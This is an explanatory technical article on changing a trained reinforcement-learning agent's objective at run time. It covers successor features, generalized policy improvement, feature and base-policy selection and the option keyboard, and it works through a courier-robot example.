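# Changing an agent's goal at run time with successor features, generalized policy improvement and entropy-regularized composition

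## Changing what a trained agent pursues

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it a high total of a numerical signal called reward. The designer normally fixes the reward before training, and the trained agent pursues whatever that reward favoured, even if priorities have since changed. For example, a site manager who let a delivery robot cut through a yard last month may want it kept out today, and retraining the robot may take far longer than the manager can wait.

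Researchers have therefore built agents whose objective someone can change after training, by supplying new numbers or by combining behaviours the agent has learned. Retargeting means changing the objective without training the agent's networks further. The overseer is the person or organisation entitled to retarget the agent.

### Rewards, policies and values

For example, a courier robot might carry parcels across a company's site. At every step, its sensors measure three quantities: parcels delivered, energy used, and entries into a restricted fenced yard. The robot is at a junction with one parcel. It can turn left and cross the yard to reach the customer's door in two steps, or turn right and follow a road that gets it there in three. Each step of driving uses one unit of energy, waiting uses none, and delivery ends the trip.

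A state is the part of the agent's situation that matters for what happens next, such as the robot being at the junction with a parcel aboard. An action is a choice available to the agent in that state, such as turning left. The reward is the number the agent receives for a single step, such as 10 points for a delivered parcel minus 1 point per unit of energy. A policy is a rule, such as "take the shortest way to the door", that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

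The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, ten points on the second step count as 9 at the junction, and ten points on the third step count as 8.1. Murphy's (2024) overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the effect of γ with a row of five squares that has a goal at one end. At γ = 0, only the move directly into the goal has any value. At γ = 1, every move has the same value because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the values don't help it choose. At γ = 0.9, the values favour the shortest path.

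The action value, Q, is the expected discounted reward from taking an action in a state and then following a given policy π:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^\pi\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\cdots \mid s,a\right]$$

For a robot that takes the shortest way from wherever it stands, turning left is worth −1 + 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 7.1. Turning right is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × (10 − 1) = 5.39.

An agent can use action values to improve its policy by switching, in each state, to the action with the highest value under its present policy. The resulting policy is at least as good in every state. A robot whose policy was to turn right at the junction would compare the value of turning right (5.39) with that of turning left (7.1) and turn left from then on. Murphy proves in matrix form that the new policy is never worse. Taking the best-valued action now and following the old policy afterwards cannot be worse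 than following the old policy throughout. The same holds at each later step, and replacing the old choice at every step turns the old policy into the new one. Much of reinforcement learning consists of repeatedly estimating a policy's values and improving the policy in this way.

### Why a new reward does not reach a trained policy

Suppose the overseer now decides that each entry into the yard should subtract 5 points from the reward. Editing the reward function doesn't change how the robot drives, because the robot chooses actions using its stored action values, which are still 7.1 for left and 5.39 for right.

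No one can repair the stored values by hand either, because the 7.1 is a sum that doesn't show how much came from the parcel, how much came from energy, or whether the route touched the yard. A network that stores only the policy contains even less information, since it gives only an instruction to turn left.

The error also spreads well beyond the yard. As Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Predictive representations*, a survey covering machine learning and neuroscience, each stored value sums the rewards expected over a stretch of the future. A changed reward in one place therefore alters the correct value of every state from which the policy later passes through that place. The agent has to relearn all of these values, even though the site, the roads and the robot's motors have not changed.

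### Storing the features apart from their weights

The remedy is to keep the sum open. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, begin by writing the reward for a step as a weighted sum of measured quantities:

$$r(s,a,s')=\phi(s,a,s')^\top w$$

The features φ are quantities measured over the step from state s to state s′. For the courier, they are parcels, energy and yard entries, in that order. The task weights w set how much each feature counts. The original objective has w = (10, −1, 0), and the revised one has w = (10, −1, −5).

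The reward functions that some choice of w can produce form the span of the features. A bonus for deliveries before noon lies outside the courier's span, because none of its features records the time. Barreto and colleagues remark that the linear form is not restrictive, since a designer can always include a desired reward among the features. That holds for rewards the designer thinks of before training, but it doesn't help an overseer who thinks of one afterwards.

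With the reward in this form, the action value comes apart in a few lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^\pi(s,a) &= \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\cdots \mid s,a\right]\\
&= \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\phi_1^\top w+\gamma\,\phi_2^\top w+\gamma^2\phi_3^\top w+\cdots \mid s,a\right]\\
&= \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\phi_1+\gamma\,\phi_2+\gamma^2\phi_3+\cdots \mid s,a\right]^\top w\\
&= \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w
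\end{aligned}$$

The second line substitutes the weighted sum for each reward. The third moves w outside the expectation, because w is the same at every step of every trajectory. The remaining expectation is a vector called the successor features, ψ. Each entry is the expected discounted total of one feature when the agent takes a given action and then follows the policy.

For the courier at the junction, again with the shortest-way policy, the numbers are these.

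| Turn | Parcels | Energy | Yard entries | Value at w = (10, −1, 0) | Value at w = (10, −1, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, through the yard | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1 | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| Right, along the road | 0.81 | 2.71 | 0 | 5.39 | 5.39 |

Once the third weight changes, two short multiplications give correct values for both turns without changing any network, and the robot goes right. The robot switches to the right turn when the penalty for an entry exceeds 1.71 points.

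Successor features also obey a Bellman equation, the kind of recursion that links the value of a state to the value of the one after it:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\psi^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

Here a′ is the action the policy takes in the next state. For the left turn, the first step contributes (0, 1, 1) and the delivery step contributes 0.9 × (1, 1, 0), for a total of (0.9, 1.9, 1), as in the table. The standard algorithms for learning action values can therefore also learn ψ. They move each estimate slightly towards the features just measured plus the discounted estimate for the next state, with a vector in place of a single number.

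The derivation depends on two conditions. The first is that the environment does not change. Successor features summarise what a policy brings about in one environment, so if somebody locks the yard gate, the stored 0.9 parcels for the left turn is wrong. Barreto and colleagues assume throughout that only the reward changes.

The other condition, which is easier to overlook, is that ψ belongs to one policy. Multiplying it by new weights gives the value of the *old* policy under the new reward, which may be well below the best attainable. Suppose the overseer wants the robot to stay where it is and sets w = (0, −1, −5). Standing still forever would score 0. But ψ for waiting is based on the old policy, under which the robot resumes its trip through the yard one step later, so waiting scores −6.21, against −6.9 for left and −2.71 for right. The robot therefore turns right. One step down the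 road, waiting scores −1.71 and driving on scores −1.9, so the robot stops in the middle of the road. The guarantee of policy improvement has held, since the old policy would have scored −6.9 and the new one scores −1, but the robot has not stayed where the overseer wanted it. If it had also learned a policy of standing still, it could have compared the two. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) makes this comparison by choosing, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of several trained policies.

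Successor features build on an idea from Dayan (1993), who proposed describing each state by the states likely to follow it in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. Dayan showed on a navigation task that the usual rule for learning values could also learn this description, called the successor representation. It holds the expected discounted number of visits to every state, which is practical for a small grid but unmanageable for a robot with a camera. Barreto and colleagues extended the idea to continuous spaces by replacing visits to states with totals of features, and added GPI. Four years later, Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) presented the combination to a wider scientific readership in *Fast reinforcement learning with generalized policy updates*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

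### What retraining, goal inputs and planning cost

An overseer can always retrain the agent on a new reward. This is the most general method, because the reward can take any form, including one that no existing feature covers, but it requires a lot of experience. *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020), a plain-language companion to the journal article, estimates that an agent needs data equivalent to several weeks of uninterrupted play to learn a single Atari game. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a robot hand that needed the equivalent of 100 years of practice to handle a Rubik's cube. Until retraining ends, the agent either follows the old objective or stays idle.

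In a 2016 experiment by Barreto and colleagues, an agent crossed four rooms to a goal, picking up objects of three classes on the way. The points for each class changed every 20,000 steps, and each change began a new task, for 250 tasks in total. A method that reuses old policies earned about twice the average return of ordinary Q-learning, which learns action values directly. The agent with successor features earned more than twice as much as the policy-reuse method. This is strong evidence that knowledge from earlier tasks carries over to new ones, but weaker evidence about how well an agent performs immediately after a change, because the agent kept learning within each task and had to estimate the new weights from the rewards it received.

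*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) comes closer to the overseer's situation. It studies agents that must keep a cost low while earning reward, and compares changing only the cost weights with training the full model for another 100,000 gradient steps, a benchmark for what is achievable without the shortcut. According to the paper, the shortcut may fall short because states that didn't matter under the old objective may matter under the new one. For example, a courier that has always driven through the yard has had little chance to learn about the road.

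Another option is to train a policy that takes the goal as an input. Supplying a different goal then changes the objective without changing the network. In the usual version, however, a goal is a state to reach, so it can express "go to door 12" but not "deliver, but keep out of the yard". When Sobal and colleagues tested whether agents could evade a pursuer, they had to leave out goal-conditioned policies because these can only approach a given state, not avoid one.

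These policies also depend heavily on what the training data contains. In a world of two rooms joined by a door, four goal-conditioned methods succeeded in 86 to 96 per cent of trials after training on good data. When Sobal and colleagues removed every training trajectory that passed through the door, success fell to between 8 and 26 per cent. Not every policy that takes an input depends this much on its training data. HILP, whose input is a direction in a learned map of the states, succeeded in every trial in both conditions.

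Planning goes furthest in separating the objective from what the agent has learned. The agent learns a model that predicts the consequences of actions, then uses it to search for a good sequence each time it has to act. In *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), for example, a network turns camera images into vectors, and the planner scores each candidate sequence of actions by the distance between its predicted end point and the goal image's vector. The model contains no objective, so the overseer can change what the agent pursues by changing only the scoring rule. Sobal and colleagues made a goal-seeking planner evade a pursuer by reversing a sign. The planner stayed further from its pursuer than HILP did when its direction was reversed.

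Planning requires computation at every decision. Evaluation took about 100 times as long with the planner as with the model-free methods, and prediction errors accumulate over a long plan. With plentiful good data, the planner reached the goal in about 80 per cent of trials, less often than any competing method. It did best in new conditions, coping with unfamiliar mazes after training on only five layouts. All the experiments used simple simulated navigation, which leaves open whether the results carry over to physical robots.

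Successor features fall between a stored policy and a planner. Carvalho and colleagues distinguish a predictive model, which can be used to predict almost anything about the future given enough computing time, from a predictive representation, which stores certain predictions in advance. The courier has stored only how much of each feature will follow each action. This takes little extra storage. In the 2020 companion piece, a commuter who compares three routes by distance, coffee and food keeps nine numbers at the front door instead of three. However, the overseer cannot use objectives that depend on anything other than the stored features.

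### Speed, loss and authority

A change of task is called zero-shot if the agent can perform the new task without further learning or planning once it has the reward. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) point out that the customary definition also forbids "substantial computation" but sets no limit. They propose a strict standard, instant extraction, under which the work of obtaining the new policy must not grow with the number of behaviours the agent has stored. A courier that compares several trained policies fails this standard. For an overseer with a small stock of policies, the failure matters little in practice, since comparing five policies with three actions and three features takes 45 multiplications per decision.

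Obtaining the weights can take longer than using them. An overseer who thinks in terms of the features can type in three numbers, but one who has only examples of good and bad steps must fit w to them. Di Ventura and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to choose the weights that minimise the squared error between the desired reward and the weighted sum of features. If the desired reward lies outside the span of the features, the fit still produces weights, and the agent pursues the nearest objective its features can express. The resulting loss adds to the loss from having too few policies and to any error in the learned ψ.

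The ease of the change is also a weakness. After training, three numbers set the courier's objective, and anyone who can write them, whether an overseer or an intruder, can redirect it. Changing the entry weight from −5 to +5, for example, makes the left turn worth 12.1 points, and the robot deliberately enters the yard. Judging these methods therefore means asking which changes take effect at once, how much is lost compared with an agent trained for the new reward from the start, and who authorizes the change.

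## Choosing the features and the base behaviours

An overseer can change the courier robot's weights quickly, but the features and base policies are fixed during training. The designer therefore has to guess which objectives an overseer may want later. If a feature is missing, the overseer cannot express some objectives. A missing base policy is harder to notice, because the robot still accepts the new weights but performs badly on the objective they define.

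### Features written by hand

The courier's designer chose its three features by hand. The weights on hand-chosen features are easy to interpret, and anyone can check the count of yard entries against a camera at the gate. In *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, Chua, Ghosh and colleagues accept that agents with hand-chosen features learn and generalize well, but argue that the approach cannot scale to real-world applications. Their concern is reasonable for a robot that perceives the site only through camera images, since someone must first build a reliable detector of yard entries. It matters less for a robot with a parcel scanner, an energy meter and a map.

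In principle, a designer could avoid guessing which features to include. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* that in a world with finitely many states, one feature for each possible combination of state, action and next state makes every reward function a weighted sum of the features. But a site with 1,000 states and 3 actions would need 3 million features, and the agent would have to predict a total for each. Designers therefore settle for short lists, whose weighted sums cover only some reward functions.

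### What a weighted sum cannot state

Some objectives lie outside the span of the features because no feature records the relevant fact, such as whether a delivery happened before noon. Others involve only quantities the features measure, but a weighted sum can't express them because it can only scale each quantity and add the results.

Suppose one feature is the robot's speed, and the overseer wants to penalise only speeds above 5 kilometres per hour. No weight on this feature can do that, because a negative weight also penalises driving at 4, and a weight of zero doesn't penalise driving at 6. Before training, the designer could have added a feature that equals 1 above 5 kilometres per hour and 0 otherwise, but this wouldn't let an overseer later lower the limit to 4.

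Conditions of the form "both A and B" fail for a similar reason. Suppose one customer works inside the yard, so the overseer wants to deduct 5 points for an entry unless the robot delivers a parcel on the same step. Leaving energy aside, a delivery alone should score 10, an entry alone −5, and the two together 10. The first two requirements fix the weights at 10 and −5, so the two together score 5 instead of 10. A fourth feature, equal to 1 only when a delivery and an entry coincide, would fix this with a weight of 5. Adding every such combination in advance soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no features have 1,013 combinations of two or more.

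Rules about the past raise a different difficulty, because a feature is a function of a single step. To penalize each entry after the day's first by 5 points, the designer must include a count of the day's entries in the robot's state. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates* (Alver and Precup, 2021) gives two more examples from a game in which an agent collects items of two types. In one task, it must collect every item of one type before touching any of the second type. In the other, it must go for whichever type is more abundant. A fixed pair of weights can't express either task, but weights that change from state to state can.

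Successor features are also averages, so they hide differences in risk. Without discounting, a robot that enters the yard once every ten trips has the same expected total, 0.1 entries per trip, as one that enters ten times on a single trip out of every hundred. An overseer who would tolerate the first robot but not the second cannot express that preference by changing w.

### The rewards of training tasks as features

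A designer who does not want to write features can start from objectives instead. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, showed that the rewards of the training tasks can serve as the features for later ones. The argument takes a few lines of linear algebra. Suppose some unknown list of d features underlies D training objectives. Stack the D weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W, and the D rewards for a step form the vector

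$$\mathbf r(s,a,s')=W\phi(s,a,s')$$

If at least d of the objectives are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, the designer can invert this relation:

$$\phi=(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top\,\mathbf r$$

The features are then weighted sums of the training rewards. Any objective that is a weighted sum of the features can therefore be written as a weighted sum of the training rewards, even if the features are unknown.

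Suppose the courier trains on r₁ with weights (10, −1, 0), r₂ with (10, −1, −5) and r₃ with (0, −1, 0). An overseer who wants (8, −2, −3) can obtain it as 0.2r₁ + 0.6r₂ + 1.2r₃. This would be impossible without r₃, because r₁ and r₂ both weight a parcel ten times as heavily as a unit of energy, and so does every mixture of them. With only r₁ and r₂, the overseer could change the penalty for entering the yard but not the weight of energy relative to parcels. The mixing coefficients are also harder to interpret than feature weights, since a site manager will understand a penalty of three points per yard entry more easily than 0.6 of an old objective.

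With rewards as features, each entry of ψ is an ordinary action value, the value of one trained policy under one training objective. The agent can learn it from the rewards it receives. Barreto and colleagues wanted this because learning the features and ψ together had proved unstable. ψ is a total of features, so its learning target keeps changing while the features are still being learned. The features also depend on the data the agent collects by acting on ψ.

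The test environment was a three-dimensional room that the agent saw only through a first-person camera. The room held five objects of each of four types (televisions, balls, hats and balloons), and each task set the number of points for each type. On tasks it had not trained on, the agent performed very well almost at once, because it only had to fit the weights. Agents that learned each new task from the images caught up with it on some tasks and occasionally overtook it. The weight-fitting agent also coped with tasks in which some objects had negative points, although it had trained only on positive rewards.

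In another test, the researchers chose training tasks that always gave the third and fourth object types the same reward, so the agent could not represent any task that valued them differently. On such tasks, its performance sometimes dropped, but generally not by much. This is reassuring about small gaps in the span, but a wrong weight in an object-collecting game loses only a few points. The same kind of gap could be more serious for the courier robot, which would ignore the fence if its features did not distinguish the yard from the road.

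### Learning features from experience

The remaining option is to let a neural network find the features itself, usually from images. The obvious training rule adjusts the features and ψ together until they satisfy the Bellman equation, by minimising

$$\left\|\phi(s')+\gamma\,\psi(s',a')-\psi(s,a)\right\|^2$$

Chua and colleagues prove that this rule has a useless solution, known as representation collapse. With γ at 0.9, a network that outputs 1 for every feature and 10 for every entry of ψ in every state has an error of 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. A courier with this network would give every action the same value under any weights, so the overseer could not affect its choices by entering new ones. The researchers also saw the successor features of different situations become nearly identical during training in a small two-room world, where the agent performed poorly.

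Several remedies exist, but most have drawbacks. One makes the network reconstruct the image from its features, which prevents collapse but can hinder learning the task because the network has to retain irrelevant details. Another pushes the features to be orthogonal, so that they carry separate information, but this takes a lot of computation. A third trains the features before the agent meets any task, but this training has to be repeated when the environment changes.

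Chua and colleagues propose two simpler errors to minimise. The first is the difference between the reward received and φᵀw, and they reduce it by adjusting only w. The second is the usual error in the action value ψᵀw, and they reduce it by adjusting the features and ψ. If rewards differ between states, constant features cannot reduce both errors to zero. In mazes where the task changed several times, an agent trained this way transferred better to later tasks than a standard deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network) and than agents with the reconstruction or orthogonality constraint.

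An overseer needs features that do more than avoid collapse. Both errors involve rewards that the agent has received, so this training does not push the features to express an objective that has never come up. The agents in these tests also kept learning after every change of task, so the tests do not show whether the learned features would support a change of weights with no further training.

### Which features suit unknown objectives

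When the future objectives are unknown, a designer can look for the features that would do best on average. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, identifies them for three kinds of random objective: a reward at a single random goal, an independent random reward everywhere (dense rewards), and a random number of scattered rewards with random sizes and signs. In each case, the agent approximates the reward by a weighted sum of its features and acts on that approximation. The same features are best in all three cases, which is surprising given how different the tasks are.

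The calculation assumes that the agent stays close to a reference policy π₀, such as the one that collected the training data. The agent pays a penalty, multiplied by a constant T, for departing from π₀, and Ollivier takes T to be large. The return of the agent, including the penalty, is then approximately

$$G_{\text{ref}}+\frac{1}{2T(1-\gamma)}\left(\|A\|^2-\|\hat A-A\|^2\right)$$

G_ref is the return of the reference policy. A is the advantage, or how much better each action is than the reference policy's average choice in the same state, and Â is the agent's estimate of A from the features. The double bars denote average size over the training data. An agent thus gains from its features to the extent that it can use them to tell which action is better.

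The best features are therefore the reward functions that produce the largest advantages for their size. A feature that records rain over the site would be useless to the courier because the turn it takes at the junction doesn't affect the rain.

In a deterministic environment with γ close to 1, the best features are the leading eigenfunctions of

$$\Delta^{-1}+(\Delta^{-1})^*$$

The first term is a version of Dayan's successor representation, the table of expected future visits, for the reference policy. The second is its counterpart with time running backwards. An operator's eigenfunctions are the patterns it only rescales, and the leading ones in this case vary slowly across the environment. For the courier, one might have high values on the east side of the site and low values on the west. When γ is close to 0, fine differences between neighbouring actions matter instead.

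Ollivier also shows that, for goals and dense rewards, the average Bellman error of the values obtained from a list of features depends only on the number of independent features. A designer therefore cannot use this error to tell a good list from a bad one of the same length.

The result helps explain some earlier findings but offers less practical guidance. In previous tests, the best performers were forward-backward features (described in a later section) and another family of slowly varying functions, both of which come close to Ollivier's optimum. But Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the optimal features and says it is unclear how far the approximation holds in practice. It may not hold if an overseer wants a yard-crossing courier to stop using the yard altogether, because that requires a large departure from the reference policy. The features are also optimal only on average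 over random objectives, so they may serve a particular objective poorly. For example, a small yard may contribute too little to the average to get its own feature, even if the overseer cares most about keeping the courier out of it.

A companion paper, Ollivier's *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (2025), drops the requirement to stay near a reference policy, and the best features are then no longer the same for each kind of objective. For random goals, any features that distinguish the states are enough. For dense random rewards, the best features can be extremely narrow. If the agent can reach any state and stay there, γ is close to 1 and only one feature is allowed, the optimal feature is zero everywhere except at two states. The agent compares the rewards at those two states and goes to the better one. This is the best use of a single feature on average, but it doesn't help an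 overseer whose objective concerns a third state. Ollivier suggests training on a mixture of reward types, but says it is unknown how well this works.

The same paper describes a way to overcome the linear limit. The agent first forms a rough summary of the new reward, then uses features that depend on that summary to describe the reward more finely. According to Ollivier, earlier work proved that two such rounds are enough for full expressiveness.

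### Enough features and useless behaviours

Even with a perfect list of features, an agent needs suitable base behaviours to pursue the objectives those features can express. Barreto and colleagues illustrate this by reversing the signs of their training rewards, so that every object carries a negative reward. The reversed rewards have the same span as the originals, but standing still is now optimal in every training task. An agent that has learned only to stand still is of little use when objects become valuable.

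The same can happen to the courier. Suppose it trains on three objectives, (−1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, −1), which penalise parcels, energy and yard entries respectively. These span every objective that the three features can express. Standing still is optimal for each of them, so the robot may learn nothing else. When the overseer asks for (10, −1, −5), the robot evaluates each action assuming it will stand still afterwards. Turning left uses energy and enters the yard, which scores −6. Turning right scores −1, and waiting scores 0. The robot therefore waits at the junction forever with the parcel aboard, although its predictions are all correct, and it would deliver only if it were placed one step from the door.

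Barreto and colleagues left open how to choose base policies that work well across all objectives. Later work has given several answers, and those that use fewer policies require stricter conditions.

### One policy for each feature

Alver and Precup's method needs only one policy per feature. They train each policy with a positive weight on its own feature and negative weights on the others, so it learns to collect one thing and avoid everything else. They prove that GPI over this set attains the highest possible total reward for every choice of weights.

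The proof relies on strict conditions. Actions must have deterministic outcomes, since chance could otherwise push the agent into something it meant to avoid. The features must be independent, which requires, among other things, that the agent can always collect everything that counts towards one feature without triggering any other. The courier fails this condition because it cannot deliver a parcel without using energy. Finally, the total is undiscounted, so a policy that takes forty steps to collect the same items counts as equally good as one that takes ten.

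Alver and Precup tested the idea on a 10-by-10 grid with two types of item. Two policies, each trained to collect one type and avoid the other, performed well on all 17 test objectives, and adding up to three more policies brought no improvement. Earlier studies had by default used a more obvious pair, each trained to collect one type and ignore the other. That pair did badly when the objective was to collect one type and avoid the other, because neither policy had been trained to avoid anything. Three other published methods for building varied sets of policies also produced sets that did poorly on some objectives.

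The researchers considered objectives that penalize both types uninteresting, so they left them out. An overseer might disagree, since such an objective is an instruction to leave everything alone.

### An optimal policy for every weighting

A more general answer comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents that have to balance several rewards. A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every allowed choice of weights. In terms of successor features averaged over the starting states, it is

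$$\{\psi^\pi \mid \text{for some } w,\ \psi^\pi\cdot w\ge\psi^{\pi'}\cdot w\ \text{ for every policy }\pi'\}$$

*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) proves that GPI over such a set is optimal for every allowed weighting. It also adapts an existing algorithm, optimistic linear support, to build the set one policy at a time.

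The algorithm requires weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1, so the designer records the courier's costs as negative numbers.

| Behaviour from the junction | Parcels | Energy (negative) | Yard entries (negative) | Value at (1, 0, 0) | Value at (10/19, 0, 9/19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the yard | 0.9 | −1.9 | −1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Take the road | 0.81 | −2.71 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
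| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm first trains on weightings that give a single feature all the weight. Training produces the route through the yard when only parcels count and standing still when only energy counts. Standing still is also among the best policies when only yard entries count. Suppose the robot has these two policies. Each is better than the other in some region of the possible weightings, and the algorithm checks the corner points of these regions. One corner is (10/19, 0, 9/19), where both policies score 0. Training there produces the road route, which scores 0.43, and adding this policy creates new corners. Training at the new corners yields no better behaviour, so the algorithm stops with three policies.

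Checking only the corners is enough because, by a theorem from 1988, a set of policies always falls furthest short of the optimum at a corner weighting. The algorithm is called "optimistic" because it calculates an upper limit on how much a new policy could gain at each corner and trains first where that limit is highest. The number of rounds grows at most in proportion to the number of policies in the finished set plus the number of its corners. The designer can stop early and accept a small known shortfall.

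In experiments, far fewer policies than the full set were often enough. In a standard test where a submarine must balance the value of treasure against time, GPI over three policies reproduced every behaviour in the complete set. With a simulated robot arm and four targets, the algorithm solved the problem after five rounds, while competing methods had not matched it after three times as many rounds. In the four-room world, a competing method did better for the first five rounds and then stopped improving. Alver and Precup's independent policies performed poorly there, probably because rewards were discounted.

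The guarantee assumes that each round of training finds an optimal policy, or a nearly optimal one if the overseer accepts a small loss. It covers only trips that begin in the starting states used in training, so it may not hold for a robot redirected halfway across the yard. Alegre and colleagues justify the restriction on weights by noting that multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but that does not cover a change of sign. If an overseer may want the robot to seek something on one day and avoid it on another, the designer has to include both the feature and its negative. That lengthens the feature list, and the number of policies in a convex coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of features.

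### Weights that change from state to state

The option keyboard, introduced in 2019, gets more behaviours out of a given set of policies. Under GPI, the agent applies the overseer's weights in every state. With the keyboard, a second trained network, the meta-policy ω, picks the weights to apply in each state:

$$\pi(s,w)\in\arg\max_a\ \max_{\pi_i}\ \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot\omega(s,w)$$

The name comes from an analogy in which the base policies are the keys and each choice of weights is a chord. If ω always returns w, the formula reduces to GPI.

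In their 2025 paper, Alegre and colleagues give an algorithm for choosing the keyboard's base policies. It starts with a single policy and trains the meta-policy on corner weightings. It then looks for a state in which some action would score higher than the one the keyboard selects. If it finds one, the present base policies cannot produce the best behaviour for that weighting, so it trains a new policy. It also discards policies that have become redundant, and stops when no corner needs a new one. They prove that the finished keyboard is optimal for every allowed weighting and never needs more base policies than a convex coverage set. The proof assumes that training succeeds for both the base policies and the meta-policy, and that the meta-policy finds the best behaviour whenever the base policies can express it.

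In Minecart, a mining game with three features, two or three base policies came close to the best possible performance. In a task where a robot arm moves a block, the option keyboard's lead over optimistic linear support widened as the number of features rose from two to eight. The comparison put the option keyboard at a disadvantage, because half of its training budget went to the meta-policy. A simulated motorway drive shows how the method works. The car followed a policy for driving fast while the right-hand lane was occupied, switched to one for keeping right when the lane cleared, and then sped up again.

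The keyboard can also pursue an objective outside the span if, in every state, the best behaviour for that objective agrees with a policy that is optimal for some weighting. Collecting all items of one type before the other is such an objective, and agents using the keyboard learned it faster than agents using Alver and Precup's independent policies. However, the researchers trained a new meta-policy for it, which is quicker than starting from nothing but is not retargeting.

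Other objectives remain out of reach. Suppose three one-way routes leave the junction, identical except that they pass through the yard zero, one and two times, and the overseer wants exactly one pass. A negative weight on entries favours the first route, a positive weight favours the third, and a weight of zero leaves the robot indifferent among all three. No weight makes the middle route the only best choice, so the meta-policy cannot reliably produce it. Alegre and colleagues use a similar small example to prove that the keyboard cannot achieve some objectives even with a complete convex coverage set.

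The keyboard needs fewer policies, but it also makes the agent harder to inspect. Under GPI, an overseer can multiply the stored totals by the chosen weights and see why the robot turned right. The keyboard puts a learned network between the overseer's weights and the ones the robot applies, and an error in that network can change the behaviour even if every base policy is sound.

### The cost of training and storage

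Each base policy needs its own ψ, so adding policies means there is more to learn and store. When the training rewards serve as features and each has its own policy, the agent has to evaluate every policy under every reward. Three training tasks therefore require 9 value functions, and twenty require 400. The experiments in the three-dimensional room took hundreds of millions of steps. In their 2025 experiments, Alegre and colleagues saved space by training a single network that takes the weights as an input, instead of a separate network for each base policy.

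An overseer may still discover after training that a feature is missing. For example, a nursery might open beside the road, and the courier robot should avoid passing it at certain hours. The old successor features stay correct, and the designer can add an entry to ψ for each base policy, using recorded trips if they show when the robot passed the nursery. The overseer can then state the new objective. But none of the old policies was trained to avoid the nursery, so the robot will also need a new policy unless one of the old ones happens to take another route.

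## Switching the objective at run time with generalized policy improvement

Once a trained agent has its features and base policies, an overseer can give it a new objective. The agent then uses generalized policy improvement to turn the stored successor features ψ of every base policy into behaviour in four steps.

1. Obtain the task weights w for the new objective.
2. In the current state, multiply ψ by w for every base policy and every action. Each product is the value, under the new objective, of taking that action and following that policy afterwards.
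3. Take the action with the largest product.
4. In the state that results, go back to step 2, or to step 1 if the overseer has changed the objective.

As a formula, the agent's policy is

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\ \max_i\ \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w$$

The agent compares all the base policies again at every step, so it is not committed to the one that gave the highest value. It uses that policy only to estimate what will happen after the current step. New weights therefore take effect at the next decision, even halfway through a trip.

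### The courier at a junction

Suppose the courier robot now sets out with a full load and has two base policies. The designer trained policy A to deliver as many parcels as possible, and policy B to deliver while saving energy and avoiding the yard. The overseer sets w = (1, −0.2, −3), so one yard entry cancels three parcels, and five units of energy cancel one parcel. At one junction, the stored totals give these values.

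| Turn, and policy followed afterwards | Parcels | Energy | Yard entries | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then A | 10 | 12 | 2 | 10 − 2.4 − 6 = 1.6 |
| Right, then A | 8 | 9 | 0 | 8 − 1.8 − 0 = 6.2 |
| Left, then B | 7 | 6 | 1 | 7 − 1.2 − 3 = 2.8 |
| Right, then B | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 − 0.6 − 0 = 5.4 |

The largest value is 6.2, so the robot turns right. Policy A alone would turn left here, as it did in training, and score 1.6. Policy B alone would turn right and score 5.4. The robot can expect at least 6.2 because it can turn right as B would and then drive as A would.

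If the overseer raises the penalty on energy use to 0.5 per unit, the four values become −2, 3.5, 1 and 4.5. The robot still turns right, but the highest value now comes from policy B, which uses less energy.

### Where the weights come from

The quickest way to obtain w is to type it in, but the overseer must then know what each feature measures and how much of one to trade for another. An overseer can easily get a weight's sign right and its size wrong. For example, an overseer who wants the robot out of the yard might set the weight on yard entries to −0.5, thinking any penalty will do. With energy still at −0.2, turning left and following A then scores 6.6, against 6.2 for turning right, so the robot drives into the yard. The penalty must exceed 0.7 for the right turn to score higher. An overseer who checks the stored totals first can catch the mistake, because they show two yard entries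 for turning left and following A. Typing in w is hardly an option when a neural network has learned the features, because nobody can say what a weight on an unnamed feature would mean.

An overseer who cannot put the trade-off into numbers can rate a sample of steps instead and leave the weights to least-squares regression:

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\sum_k\left(r_k-\phi_k^\top w\right)^2$$

Here r_k is the rating of step k and φ_k is its feature vector. For example, the overseer might rate an ordinary step along the road at −0.2, a step that ends with a delivery at 0.8, and a step into the yard at −3.2. Each step uses one unit of energy, so the feature vectors are (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the only weights that fit all three ratings are (1, −0.2, −3).

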